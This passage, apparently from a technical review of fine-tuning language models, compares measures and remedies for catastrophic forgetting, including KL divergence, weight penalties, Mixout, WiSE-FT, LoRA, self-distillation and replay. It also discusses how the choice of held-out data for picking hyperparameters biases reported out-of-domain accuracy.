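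averaged over many inputs. Suppose the original model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" 0.3, and fine-tuning changes these to 0.9 and 0.1. Then the divergence is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.9}+0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.1}=-0.176+0.330=0.154 \text{ nats}$$

With the two models swapped, it is 0.116. The version with the original model first is called forward KL and the other reverse KL.

KL divergence measures how much the model's output probabilities change, which can be a lot even when its answers stay the same. In this example the model still answers "Yes", whereas a drop in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 flips the answer with a divergence of only 0.0008. Raising the probability of a correct answer from 0.9 to 0.999 gives a divergence of 0.37 without changing the answer.

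### Weight distance is a poor warning sign

Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, use an approximation that shows what the length of the change leaves out. At the end of pretraining, the gradient of the pretraining loss is close to zero, so a small weight change $\Delta\theta$ raises that loss by about

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top}H\,\Delta\theta$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. Take two weights, one with a curvature of 100 and the other with a curvature of 1. Moving the first by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the loss, and moving the second by 0.1 adds 0.005. The distance is the same and the damage differs by a factor of 100.

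Joshi and colleagues wanted a warning sign that would let them stop a harmful run early without testing the model's old abilities. They tracked absolute and relative weight drift in the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms, in runs on thousands of examples. Neither drift in any of these norms nor the loss on the new task differed noticeably between settings that caused catastrophic forgetting and settings that didn't. They give no drift figures, so a weak relationship may still exist. The lack of a clear difference may be partly because the settings that forgot little often combined low learning rates with small batches. Halving both the learning rate and the batch size doubles the number of steps, so the maximum distance the weights can move stays the same.

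A model's answers and its internal knowledge can also change at very different speeds. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, then fine-tuned them on sequences that used only half of its rules. The models quickly stopped producing the omitted rules, but could still interpret them when they appeared in the context and predict what came next. They lost this ability only after orders of magnitude more steps.

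The learning rate $\eta$ affected the two kinds of loss differently. The models stopped using the deleted rules after a time proportional to $1/\eta$, as expected if the steps all push in the same direction. Their internal representations decayed after a time proportional to $1/\eta^2$, as expected if the steps are random and partly cancel. Late in training, the distance from the original weights grew with the square root of the number of steps, which also fits random steps. Cutting the learning rate to a third therefore triples the number of steps needed to learn the new behaviour, but multiplies the number before the representations decay by nine.

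Luo and colleagues saw a similar split in an eight-layer model pretrained on English and French. When fine-tuned on English alone, the model stopped writing French long before step 100, but its representations of French deteriorated only after that. If they reintroduced French before the deterioration began, the model recovered it immediately. In Qwen2.5-Coder models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, the split appeared only in limited cases.

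A run on 16 examples in a single batch has no batch noise and ends after a few dozen steps. If the same account holds there, nearly all the damage would be the fast kind, in which answers change but most of the underlying knowledge stays intact. That would fit the milder explanation of Utama and colleagues' HANS results, a general shift towards "Yes". Luo and colleagues didn't test this, because they trained on fresh sequences at every step.

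### KL divergence and RL's Razor

In the experiments in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), the change in a model's output probabilities predicted forgetting much better than the change in its weights. The paper compares supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the correct ones more likely. On mathematics, chemistry and tool-use tasks, Qwen2.5-3B kept more of its earlier abilities with reinforcement learning when both methods reached the same accuracy on the new task.

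To find out why, they built a test small enough to give about 500 results per method, counting checkpoints from partway through runs. They first trained a small network on 500 images of handwritten digits and 500 of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothing. The digit task was to tell even numbers from odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an image of an even number.

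Many different outputs can therefore score 100%. Suppose the network gives each of the five even digits a probability of 0.2 when it sees a 4. Training it to answer "0" for every even number might leave 0.96 on "0" and 0.01 on each of the others, which gives a forward KL of 2.08 from the original probabilities. Keeping the original probabilities is just as accurate and has a KL of zero.

Shenfeld and colleagues fitted a quadratic curve of forgetting against each measure of change. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

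| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Weight change, $\ell_1$ | 0.34 |
| Weight change, $\ell_2$ weighted by sensitivity | 0.58 |
| Activation change, $\ell_1$ | 0.52 |
| Activation change, $\ell_2$ | 0.55 |

The weighted $\ell_2$ distance gives more importance to weights that strongly affect predictions on the old task, much as the curvature formula does, but it still predicts the damage far less accurately than KL.

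They also tested the idea by changing the training labels. For each image, they considered the probability distributions that include only correct labels and calculated the one with the smallest KL divergence from the original model. They then trained the network on labels drawn from that distribution, using ordinary supervised learning. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so the choice of correct answers mattered more than the training method.

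The comparison of measures comes entirely from this toy network. For the language models, Shenfeld and colleagues report an $R^2$ of 0.71 for KL. They also compared activations on random Wikipedia paragraphs, using a similarity score where 1 means no change. The score was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning, which agrees with the difference in forgetting. Their supervised runs used learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $9 \times 10^{-5}$, all higher than the rate that did so much damage in Lin and colleagues' experiments. So the advantage of reinforcement learning might have been smaller if the sweep had included lower rates.

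Later work found a weaker link. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 10,000 to 13,000 examples in one of three ways: on a larger model's answers, on their own correct answers collected once before training, or with reinforcement learning. The table gives the KL for Llama-3.2-1B on each new task, followed by the drop, in points, on other tasks.

| New task | Larger model's answers | Own initial answers | Reinforcement learning |
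|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 61.1, drop 26.2 | 52.4, drop 6.9 | 2.6, drop 1.6 |
| General knowledge | 48.4, drop 28.9 | 39.3, drop 34.6 | 4.1, drop 0.3 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 1,254.7, drop 24.2 | 796.7, drop 25.3 | 70.6, gain 0.6 |

Reinforcement learning has the lowest KL and the smallest drop in every row. Between the two supervised methods, the one with the higher KL had the smaller drop in two of the three rows. Similar KLs can also come with very different drops on different tasks, since a KL of 70.6 did no harm on the puzzles while 61.1 came with a 26-point drop on instructions. Across all models, methods and tasks, the correlation was 0.52, or an $R^2$ of about 0.27 for a straight line. Each KL estimate used only 100 examples, and this noise may have weakened the correlation.

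*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. Each correlation is based on six fine-tuned models.

A bound in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) suggests why the link may hold in one experiment and fail in another. If $R$ is the average reward on an old task, the change in it satisfies

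$$|\Delta R| \;\le\; B\sqrt{\frac{H}{2}\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}}$$

where $B$ is the range of possible rewards, $H$ is the answer length in tokens and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}_{\text{old}}$ is the average KL per token on the old task's inputs. For a one-word answer with a reward of 1 when it's right, a KL of 0.154 limits the change in the probability of a right answer to 0.28. In the "Yes" and "No" example, the actual change was 0.2. But a KL measured on the new task limits forgetting only if the old and new inputs are similar.

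Calculating KL needs no labels, so a user could measure it on any out-of-domain examples they have. A low value would be reassuring about retention, but for out-of-domain accuracy on the trained task, it might only mean that the model hasn't learned anything useful there. For example, a model that goes from guessing on HANS to getting most pairs right must change its outputs a lot.

### Pulling the weights back

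Several methods keep the weights near their starting point anyway. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed L2-SP (for "starting point"), a penalty like the one Utama and colleagues later used, with an extra term for a new output layer:

$$\Omega = \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta_S-\theta_S^{0}\rVert_2^2+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\lVert\theta_{\text{new}}\rVert_2^2$$

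$\theta_S$ are the weights carried over from pretraining. The new layer's weights, $\theta_{\text{new}}$, have no earlier values, so the L2-SP penalty pulls them towards zero. Ordinary weight decay pulls all weights towards zero, which pulls $\theta_S$ away from their pretrained values. On image classification with as few as 30 images per class, about 7,700 in total, L2-SP gave better accuracy on the new task than weight decay. A variant multiplies each weight's squared change by an estimate of how sensitive the original task is to that weight.

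A short calculation shows how such a pull differs from a lower learning rate. Suppose that each step moves a weight by $\eta$ in a constant direction and then removes a fraction $\eta\lambda$ of its total displacement. After $k$ steps, the weight has moved by about

$$\frac{1-(1-\eta\lambda)^k}{\lambda}$$

which never exceeds $1/\lambda$, however long the run. With $\lambda = 1{,}000$ and a rate of $10^{-5}$, the limit after 10,000 steps is 0.001 instead of 0.1. After 40 steps it is 0.00033 instead of 0.0004, which a slightly lower learning rate would also achieve. A pull of this strength matters in long runs and does little in few-shot ones.

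In the grammar experiment, Luo and colleagues found that penalizing distance from the original weights could preserve the models' representations of the deleted rules, but didn't delay the rapid change in the models' outputs. If few-shot damage is mostly of that fast kind, the penalty wouldn't address most of it. However, Utama and colleagues, who provide the main few-shot evidence, recovered some of the lost accuracy on HANS with a much stronger penalty. They didn't compare it with a lower learning rate.

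Mixout, which Lee, Cho and Kang introduced in 2019, applies the pull at random. At each step, it uses

$$\tilde\theta_i = \begin{cases}\theta_i^{0} & \text{with probability } p\\[2pt] \theta_i^{0}+\dfrac{\theta_i-\theta_i^{0}}{1-p} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

If a weight has moved from 0.5 to 0.7 and Mixout's $p$ is 0.5, the model uses 0.5 in half of the steps and 0.9 in the other half. The average is still 0.7, but switching between the two values raises the average loss wherever the loss is curved. For a weight with curvature $s$, the increase is about $\frac{s}{2}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2$, so Mixout acts like L2-SP with a stronger pull on the weights that matter most to the new task.

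Lee, Cho and Kang found that mixout, which randomly swaps some weights for their pretrained values at each training step, made BERT more accurate and more stable on datasets of about 2,500 to 8,500 examples. Zhang and colleagues later reported that the benefit shrank considerably once they corrected BERT's optimiser and trained for longer. Neither team tested mixout on a few dozen examples or on challenge sets, so it's unclear whether it protects out-of-domain accuracy better than a lower learning rate does.

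WiSE-FT, from *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021), leaves training alone and averages the weights afterwards:

$$\theta_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,\theta^{0}+\alpha\,\theta$$

In the earlier shortcut example, fine-tuning raised the shortcut's weight from 0 to 5 and changed the margin on the outside item from +3 to −2. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights with $\alpha = 0.5$ gives the shortcut a weight of 2.5. The model still gets the training items right, with a margin of +2.5, and gets the outside item right again, with a margin of +0.5. Stopping the run when the weight reached 2.5 would have given the same model, but averaging lets a user try any value of $\alpha$ without retraining.

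Real training paths aren't straight, so averaging can also produce models that no checkpoint would match. With CLIP fine-tuned on ImageNet, WiSE-FT raised accuracy on five shifted test sets by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and accuracy on ImageNet itself by 1.6 points. Averaging also helped Lin and colleagues' Gemma model, even though it had already been trained at a low learning rate. The Gemma run used 10,100 examples and the ImageNet runs used over a million, so neither result is evidence about few-shot training.

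### Does LoRA forget less?

LoRA limits the number of independent directions in which each weight matrix can change, but doesn't directly limit how far it moves. *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman and colleagues, 2024) argues that this protects earlier abilities but leads to somewhat worse performance on the new task.

Liu and colleagues reproduced that result when they trained each method only at its best learning rate for the new task. They then compared many learning rates and checkpoints. For every LoRA checkpoint of GPT-2, some full fine-tuning checkpoint had forgotten less while learning at least as much. Full fine-tuning also gave the better trade-off for Llama-2-7B, trained on a mathematics dataset of 395,000 examples. On this evidence, full fine-tuning with a lower learning rate prevents forgetting at least as well as LoRA does.

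Results that seem to favour LoRA often arise because the LoRA model learned less in the first place. In *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026), BERT learned several tasks in turn, each with thousands of examples. It lost 19.9 points of accuracy on earlier tasks with full fine-tuning and 0.6 with LoRA. Yet its final average accuracy was 64.5% with full fine-tuning and 59.5% with LoRA, so the LoRA model must have learned each task much less well to begin with.

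*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) compares full fine-tuning and LoRA after the model has learned the same amount with each. On questions from the MMLU knowledge test, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned 168 new answers with either method, but lost 188 old ones with full fine-tuning and 176 with LoRA. On medical questions, the model lost slightly more old answers with LoRA, 286 against 264.

The learning rate matters within LoRA too. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) compares LoRA with five other methods that train few weights. LoRA forgot the least in nine of 12 settings. In one of the other three, it forgot the most, after the selection procedure had picked an unusually high learning rate for it.

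None of these comparisons was few-shot. Mosbach and colleagues did use LoRA with small sets of examples, and its HANS accuracy was about the same as when they trained all the weights. LoRA is still useful for saving memory. O'Neill and colleagues found that, with 5,000 examples, LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's reduction in validation loss.

### Training on the model's own outputs

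If forgetting is a change in outputs on old data, a direct remedy is to penalise that change. The original pretraining data is usually unavailable, but a language model can generate similar text itself. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, sampled text from a frozen copy of the original model, giving it only the token that marks the start of a document. They then trained on

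$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$$

with the KL measured on that generated text.

In one experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct was fine-tuned on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of knowledge and reasoning, and it worked equally well when applied to another model's pretraining data. Ordinary next-token training on that data caused more forgetting than no replay, perhaps because the model then had to learn an unfamiliar kind of text as well as Verilog.

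This method does more than a lower learning rate does. In a test with a 205-million-parameter model, every method used a rate of $10^{-5}$, and the runs with the KL penalty still forgot least. (LoRA learned less and forgot more in this test, but the rate was one hundredth of the best LoRA rate O'Neill and colleagues found.) When small models trained to the same loss on new text without replay, they forgot less at lower rates but needed proportionally more steps. Replay let them train quickly at a high rate and forget little.

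But the model needs spare capacity. When Marek, Cho and colleagues pretrained a model of 6 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, it could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English.

They did not test few-shot training. By default they used one generated text for every four new examples, so 40 steps on a batch of 16 would include only 160 texts. Few if any would resemble HANS pairs. Applying the penalty to unlabelled sentence pairs would cover HANS pairs better, but it would also hold the model near its original accuracy on HANS, which was 62.6% for RoBERTa-large.

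Self-distillation uses the model's own outputs to learn the new task itself. In the version that Joshi and colleagues describe, the student $\pi_\theta$ writes an answer $\hat y$. The teacher $\pi_T$ is a slowly updated copy of the same model that also has the correct worked answer $y^*$ in its prompt. Training brings the student's probabilities closer to the teacher's at each token of the student's answer:

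$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi_\theta}\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,y^*,\hat y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,\hat y_{<t})\big)$$

Joshi and colleagues found that ordinary fine-tuning came close to the other method on two of three tasks once they had tuned both for retention as well as new-task accuracy.

Forgetting also depends on when the training answers are sampled. In the table from Chen, Razin and colleagues, training on answers collected once from the original model still caused severe forgetting. Forgetting was mild or absent when they collected new answers at the start of every epoch.

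Sampling helps little with one-word labels. If a model can answer only "Yes" or "No" and training keeps only its correct answers, the result is the ordinary labelled training set. Self-distillation could still help by limiting confidence. If the teacher gives the right label a probability of 0.9, training stops raising the student's margin once it reaches 2.2. In the shortcut example, the outside margin would stay at +0.8, and further epochs wouldn't flip the answer unless the teacher also grew more confident. Setting the target probability to 0.9 by hand, a technique called label smoothing, would impose the same limit without a teacher.

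## Which held-out data should choose the settings?

Each remedy so far requires choosing a setting, such as a learning rate, a stopping point or the strength of a penalty. The usual method is to try several values and keep the one that scores best on held-out data. If the held-out data is in-domain, a shortcut that works on the training examples also works on it, so relying on the shortcut doesn't lower the score.

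Mosbach and colleagues compared three ways to choose a checkpoint from each of their runs with 16 examples. They took the one with the best in-domain accuracy, the last one, or the one with the best accuracy on HANS. When they chose by in-domain accuracy, only the largest OPT models did well on HANS. When they chose by accuracy on HANS, smaller models did too, and seven of the ten 2.7-billion-parameter models trained on RTE scored at least as high on HANS as on RTE. Some of the last checkpoints trained on RTE did well on HANS, but those trained on MNLI typically did badly.

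The table below, inferred from their significance tables, shows how many points the average accuracy changed when they selected by HANS instead of in-domain accuracy. Rounding could shift any figure by a point.

| OPT model | Trained on RTE: HANS | Trained on RTE: RTE | Trained on MNLI: HANS | Trained on MNLI: MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | +1 | −4 | 0 | −4 |
| 350M | +1 | −2 | +1 | −4 |
| 1.3B | +1 | −3 | +3 | −4 |
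| 2.7B | +8 | −6 | +3 | −4 |
| 6.7B | +4 | −3 | +3 | −5 |
| 13B | +4 | −2 | +3 | −4 |
| 30B | +7 | −3 | +10 | −5 |

The gain on HANS exceeded the in-domain drop at 2.7 billion parameters and above for RTE, but only at 30 billion for MNLI. The Pythia models, trained on RTE, gained 2 to 8 points on HANS and lost 1 to 5 in-domain.

Part of the drop in in-domain accuracy is probably due to chance. RTE's validation set has only 277 pairs, so the best checkpoint's score on it is partly luck, and choosing a checkpoint by any other rule gives up that luck. Chance matters much less on the 10,000 lexical-overlap pairs in HANS, but Mosbach and colleagues used the same pairs to choose checkpoints and to report their accuracy. Their result shows that many runs contained a checkpoint that was better on HANS, but not whether that checkpoint would also be better on a third dataset.

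### Are 50 outside examples enough?

People who are short of labels are unlikely to have 10,000 out-of-domain examples, so Mosbach and colleagues also tried selection with 50. They measured HANS accuracy throughout training for the three runs of the 13-billion-parameter model on 128 examples, using both the full set of pairs and 50 random ones. The two accuracy curves had a correlation of 0.99.

A correlation this high seems odd at first, because accuracy measured on 50 items has a standard error of almost 7 points. The explanation is that every checkpoint faced the same 50 items. If those happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, and a correlation ignores a constant shift. What matters for choosing is the error in the difference between two checkpoints, which is

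$$\sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}$$

where $n$ is the number of items, $d$ is the share of items that exactly one of the two checkpoints gets right, and $\delta$ is the true difference in accuracy.

If one checkpoint has an accuracy of 55% and another 80%, with $d = 0.35$, the difference is 25 points and its standard error is 7.6, so the better checkpoint will almost always score higher on 50 items. If the accuracies are 76% and 80%, with $d = 0.12$, the difference is 4 points and its standard error is 4.9, and the better checkpoint will fail to score higher about a quarter of the time. The runs that Mosbach and colleagues tracked had large swings in HANS accuracy, which are easier to detect. Fifty examples can reveal a checkpoint that relies on a shortcut, but they are too few for making small adjustments to the learning rate.

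### The labels could have been training data

Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021) argue in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* that a few-shot model tuned on extra labelled examples should be compared with a model trained on all the labelled examples. For a user with 16 training examples and 50 labelled outside examples, that is a model trained on all 66. They call the common practice of tuning on a large validation set "tuned few-shot learning", and reserve "true few-shot learning" for making every choice with only the few training examples.

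They tested two ways of doing that. Cross-validation splits the examples into $K$ parts, trains on all but one part, and measures the loss on the part left out:

$$\text{CV} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal{L}\big(\text{model trained without part } k;\ \text{part } k\big)$$

With the other criterion, minimum description length, the model trains only on the parts before part $k$, so the criterion measures how quickly a method learns as examples arrive.

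In the fine-tuning test, Perez and colleagues used ADAPET, a few-shot method built on the ALBERT model, with 32 examples from each of eight language tasks. They chose among four stopping points (250 to 1,000 steps at batch size 16) and four values of a masking setting. The 16 combinations had a mean score of 73.9 across the tasks and four training sets. The combinations selected by cross-validation scored 73.0 and those selected by minimum description length scored 73.4, both slightly worse than a random pick would score on average. The best combination on the full validation sets scored 77.2.

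The result is not surprising with only 32 examples. At 74% accuracy, the standard error is nearly 8 points, while the best combination was only about 3 points better than the average one. A preliminary analysis by Perez and colleagues suggests that choosing better-than-average settings takes several thousand examples. They also tested the choice of prompt for in-context learning and found no consistent improvement when the number of examples rose from 5 to 40.

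These experiments only concern in-domain accuracy, where the extra labels would be ordinary training data. The choice is harder for outside labels, because training on them makes their domain an in-domain one. That helps if future data will resemble it, but leaves no outside data for detecting a shortcut. Mosbach and colleagues concede that a large outside set would be better used for training, which is why they tried 50 examples, but they did not train on those 50 to compare. Either way, a few-shot result should count every example that influenced any choice, as Perez and colleagues recommend.

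### Choosing on the test domain

If the outside examples that choose the settings also supply the reported score, the score is no longer a fair estimate for new data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, measured how much this matters for image classifiers. They trained on several domains at once, such as photographs and paintings, tested on one more, and compared three kinds of validation data:

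- held-out examples from the training domains, which assumes that the test domain is similar to them
- each training domain in turn, using a model trained on the others, which assumes that the test domain is another draw from the same family of domains
- held-out examples from the test domain itself, which they call the oracle and do not accept as a valid benchmark

They limited the oracle to 20 queries, one for each random choice of settings, and did not allow early stopping. The table shows out-of-domain accuracy for ordinary training. Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, has its own column because the link between a digit's colour and its label changes from one domain to the next.

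| Validation data | All seven datasets | Colored MNIST | Average of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training domains | 67.0 | 52.0 | 69.5 |
| One training domain left out | 63.8 | 34.2 | 68.7 |
| Test domain | 68.9 | 58.5 | 70.7 |

On the six other datasets, choosing settings on the test domain raised accuracy by about one point. On Colored MNIST it raised accuracy by 6.5 points with ordinary training and by 18.4 points with invariant risk minimisation, a method designed to ignore correlations that vary between domains. Colour is a shortcut in Colored MNIST, as lexical overlap is in HANS. So the choice of validation data probably matters most when a shortcut is the problem, and much less for a mild change such as a new genre of text.

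Choosing settings on a left-out training domain needs no extra labels, but it did worst. For few-shot natural language inference, a user could do something similar by training on some MNLI genres and validating on another. However, if the overlap shortcut works in every genre, as McCoy and colleagues suspected, relying on it would also raise accuracy on the left-out genre.

The standard way to choose settings on out-of-domain data without compromising the test is to use a third domain. *OoD-Bench* (2021), a comparison of image methods, calls this OoD validation and selects on data that follow neither the training nor the test distribution. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reserves one environment for selection alone and, in some experiments, gives it a shortcut whose strength is between those of the training and test environments. Where selection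 on the test domain is unavoidable, *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) recommends using several test domains at once, since settings that happen to suit one are less likely to suit them all.

### How large is the bias?

Suppose that 20 settings are equally good, with a true accuracy of 60%, and a user measures each on 100 items. The standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100}} = 4.9 \text{ points}$$

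If the 20 errors are independent and roughly normal, the largest is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero. The winning setting therefore looks about 9 points better than it is, even though it is no better than the others.

Errors are rarely independent, because the settings usually share the same test items. An item that is easy for one fine-tuned copy of a model tends to be easy for the others, so part of each score's error is common to all of them. The common part can't make one setting beat another, and only the rest creates a false winner. If the errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the expected bias shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. For settings with the same accuracy $p$,

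$$1-\rho = \frac{d}{2p(1-p)}$$

with $d$ again the share of items that exactly one of two settings gets right. At 60% accuracy and $d = 0.12$, $\rho$ is 0.75 and the bias halves.

| Settings tried | 100 items, independent errors | 100 items, $\rho = 0.75$ | 1,000 items, $\rho = 0.75$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 0.9 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 4.6 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 12.3 | 6.1 | 1.9 |

The common error still makes every setting's reported accuracy too high or too low, typically by 4 points with 100 items and $\rho = 0.75$.

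Duan and colleagues worked at almost exactly this scale. They chose their learning rate and number of epochs by accuracy on MNLI-mismatched, then reported accuracy on the same split, using 100 items. They don't say how many combinations they tried, but 20 would be a modest grid. Their fixed random seed probably gave every setting the same items, so a bias of about 5 points is more likely than 9. Even with this bias in its favor, plain fine-tuning scored no better than guessing. But the bias does weaken the case for context distillation, which led by 10 to 25 points, because distillation had one more setting, the balance between its two losses, that they also chose by out-of-domain accuracy.

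The same bias affects the best combinations in the ADAPET experiment. On COPA, a task with only 100 validation questions, the best of 16 combinations beat their average by 3.7 points. With $\rho = 0.75$, 16 equally good combinations would produce a gap of about 3.5 points by chance. The combinations may therefore have differed so little on COPA that choosing among them by cross-validation could hardly have improved accuracy.

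### Choosing for retention as well

A user who cares about a model's other abilities needs to measure those too when choosing settings. Joshi and colleagues argue that many reports of severe forgetting come from not doing this. As part of their evidence, they reran experiments by Chen, Razin and colleagues in which supervised fine-tuning caused a lot of forgetting and reinforcement learning almost none. They kept the two epochs of supervised training but lowered the learning rate to a fifth or a tenth of the original and used batches of 16 or 32 instead of 128. Each cell gives the change in points on the new task, then on other tasks.

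| Model and new task | Original rate and batch | Lower rate, smaller batch | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | +9.3, −33.0 | +12.1, +0.6 | +12.0, −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, following instructions | +22.6, −25.9 | +18.2, −1.6 | +21.4, −2.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, general knowledge | +4.3, −24.0 | +6.2, −2.7 | +8.7, −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, following instructions | +26.3, −20.8 | +24.6, −3.9 | +21.6, −0.3 |

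The lower rate removed most of the forgetting in all four cases, and on general knowledge it also improved performance on the new task. In three of the four cases, the run with the lower rate took eight times as many steps at a fifth of the rate, so its weights could move 1.6 times as far in total. The lower rate therefore did not work by limiting how far the weights could move. This fits Rofin and colleagues' finding that a few large steps do more damage than many small ones.

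Such runs show that good settings exist, but a user still has to find them. For their main experiment, Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks: 2,674 multiple-choice chemistry questions, 4,046 examples of calling software tools, and 1,501 US bar exam questions with worked explanations. They tried seven learning rates from $5 \times 10^{-6}$ to $10^{-4}$ with batch sizes of 16, 32 and 64, for a total of 21 settings, and ran each with three seeds. For self-distillation, they also tried two speeds for updating the teacher, which doubled the number of settings.

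They compared two selection rules. One takes the setting with the largest gain on the new task. The other adds the change in retention:

$$U = \Delta_{\text{new}} + \Delta_{\text{prior}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{new}}$ is the change in accuracy on the new task and $\Delta_{\text{prior}}$ is the change in average accuracy over the nine earlier abilities. In the table, each cell gives the gain on the new task and then the drop in earlier abilities.

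| Task and method | Chosen by joint score | Chosen by new task alone |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry, fine-tuning | 34.6, drop 1.4 | 36.8, drop 8.5 |
| Chemistry, self-distillation | 37.0, drop 3.2 | 38.3, drop 6.4 |
| Tool use, fine-tuning | 28.5, drop 2.8 | same setting |
| Tool use, self-distillation | 28.5, drop 2.1 | same setting |
| Bar exam, fine-tuning | 23.3, drop 9.9 | same setting |
| Bar exam, self-distillation | 26.7, drop 5.4 | 26.8, drop 8.5 |

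In the chemistry runs, choosing settings without considering retention raised accuracy on the new task by 2.2 points but lowered it by 7.1 points elsewhere. The chemistry validation set has 100 questions, which gives a standard error of about 4.6 points, so a 2.2-point gain was hard to detect when the settings were chosen. Selecting on the new task alone therefore meant picking almost at random among the good settings, some of which cause a lot of forgetting.

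The two rules led to the same settings in half of the rows, so ignoring retention sometimes makes no difference to the choice. The joint score weights a point on one narrow task the same as a point averaged over nine abilities. That is a value judgment, and someone who needs the model for many things might give the average more weight.

A forgetting budget avoids the weighting. The user sets the largest acceptable drop in earlier abilities, then chooses the settings with the biggest gain within that limit. With a budget of 2 points, fine-tuning gained 34.6 on chemistry and self-distillation gained 31.2. On tool use, fine-tuning gained 25.1 and self-distillation gained 27.1. With a budget of 3 points, the two methods were level on both tasks.

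Self-distillation still does better than fine-tuning on the bar exam. When forgetting was limited to 3 points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points and fine-tuning gained 7.3. When the joint score chose the settings, self-distillation learned more and forgot about half as much. Much of the difference in forgetting was in mathematics, which fell by about 19 points with fine-tuning and 2 with self-distillation, whereas instruction-following fell by about 23 points with both. Many test questions reword training questions, so the task measures memory as well as legal reasoning. On all three tasks, self-distillation also had a wider range of learning rates between mild and catastrophic forgetting, but its training took about 1.9 times as much computing as fine-tuning.

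In the tool-use runs, Joshi and colleagues found that choosing checkpoints with in-domain validation examples from the training data did not reliably produce good results on the released test set, which differs from that data. The test set has only 97 examples, too few to split, so they used all of them both to choose checkpoints and to report scores. The bias described above applies to those scores, although they say that selecting on the full evaluation sets led to the same conclusions on the other tasks.

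They used at least 1,500 training examples and didn't measure accuracy on challenge sets. Their results therefore support checking retention when choosing a learning rate, but give little evidence about which rate keeps a model from relying on a shortcut. The main findings were the same with a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B.

### Making the search cheaper

Testing nine abilities for every setting takes a lot of compute, but most of them rose and fell together across the chemistry runs. Joshi and colleagues therefore tried all 84 possible sets of three abilities. For chemistry, 23 of the sets led to the same settings as all nine abilities did, for both training methods. From these they picked general knowledge (MMLU), mathematics (MATH) and the refusal of harmful prompts (WildGuardTest), then used only those three for the other two tasks. Both methods again got the same settings as with all nine.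 Any of the other 22 sets would have done nearly as well, lowering the joint score by at most 1.4 points.

A set of three tests can still mislead if all of them are multiple-choice. At the highest learning rate, scores on tests that require the model to write an answer fell by 20 to 49 points, while multiple-choice scores fell by 3 to 8. In one run on the tool-use task at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, MMLU fell by about 1 point while instruction-following fell by 33.

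They also cut the number of runs. Their search starts at the smallest batch size with the middle learning rate, $3 \times 10^{-5}$. If scores on earlier abilities drop by more than 2 points, the search moves to the middle of the lower rates. If not, it moves to the middle of the higher ones. Three runs are enough to search seven rates. A fourth run tests the best of those three rates with the next larger batch size. If the score doesn't improve, the search ends.

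On all three tasks, the search ended after four runs instead of 21. It found the best setting for chemistry and tool use. On the bar exam, its choice scored 2.7 points below the best joint score, because the best setting causes far more than 2 points of forgetting and the search moves away from such settings. Joshi and colleagues tested the method on the same sweep they had used to devise it, so it may work less well on new tasks.

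### Choosing without outside labels

Unlabelled outside text is often easy to collect. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) offers a way to use it, by measuring how often pairs of models give the same answer. Across many image datasets, models with higher in-domain accuracy also had higher out-of-domain accuracy, along a straight line once both had passed through the inverse normal curve $\Phi^{-1}$:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{out}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{Acc}_{\text{in}}) + b$$

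Agreement between pairs of models followed a line with nearly the same $a$ and $b$, and measuring agreement needs no labels.

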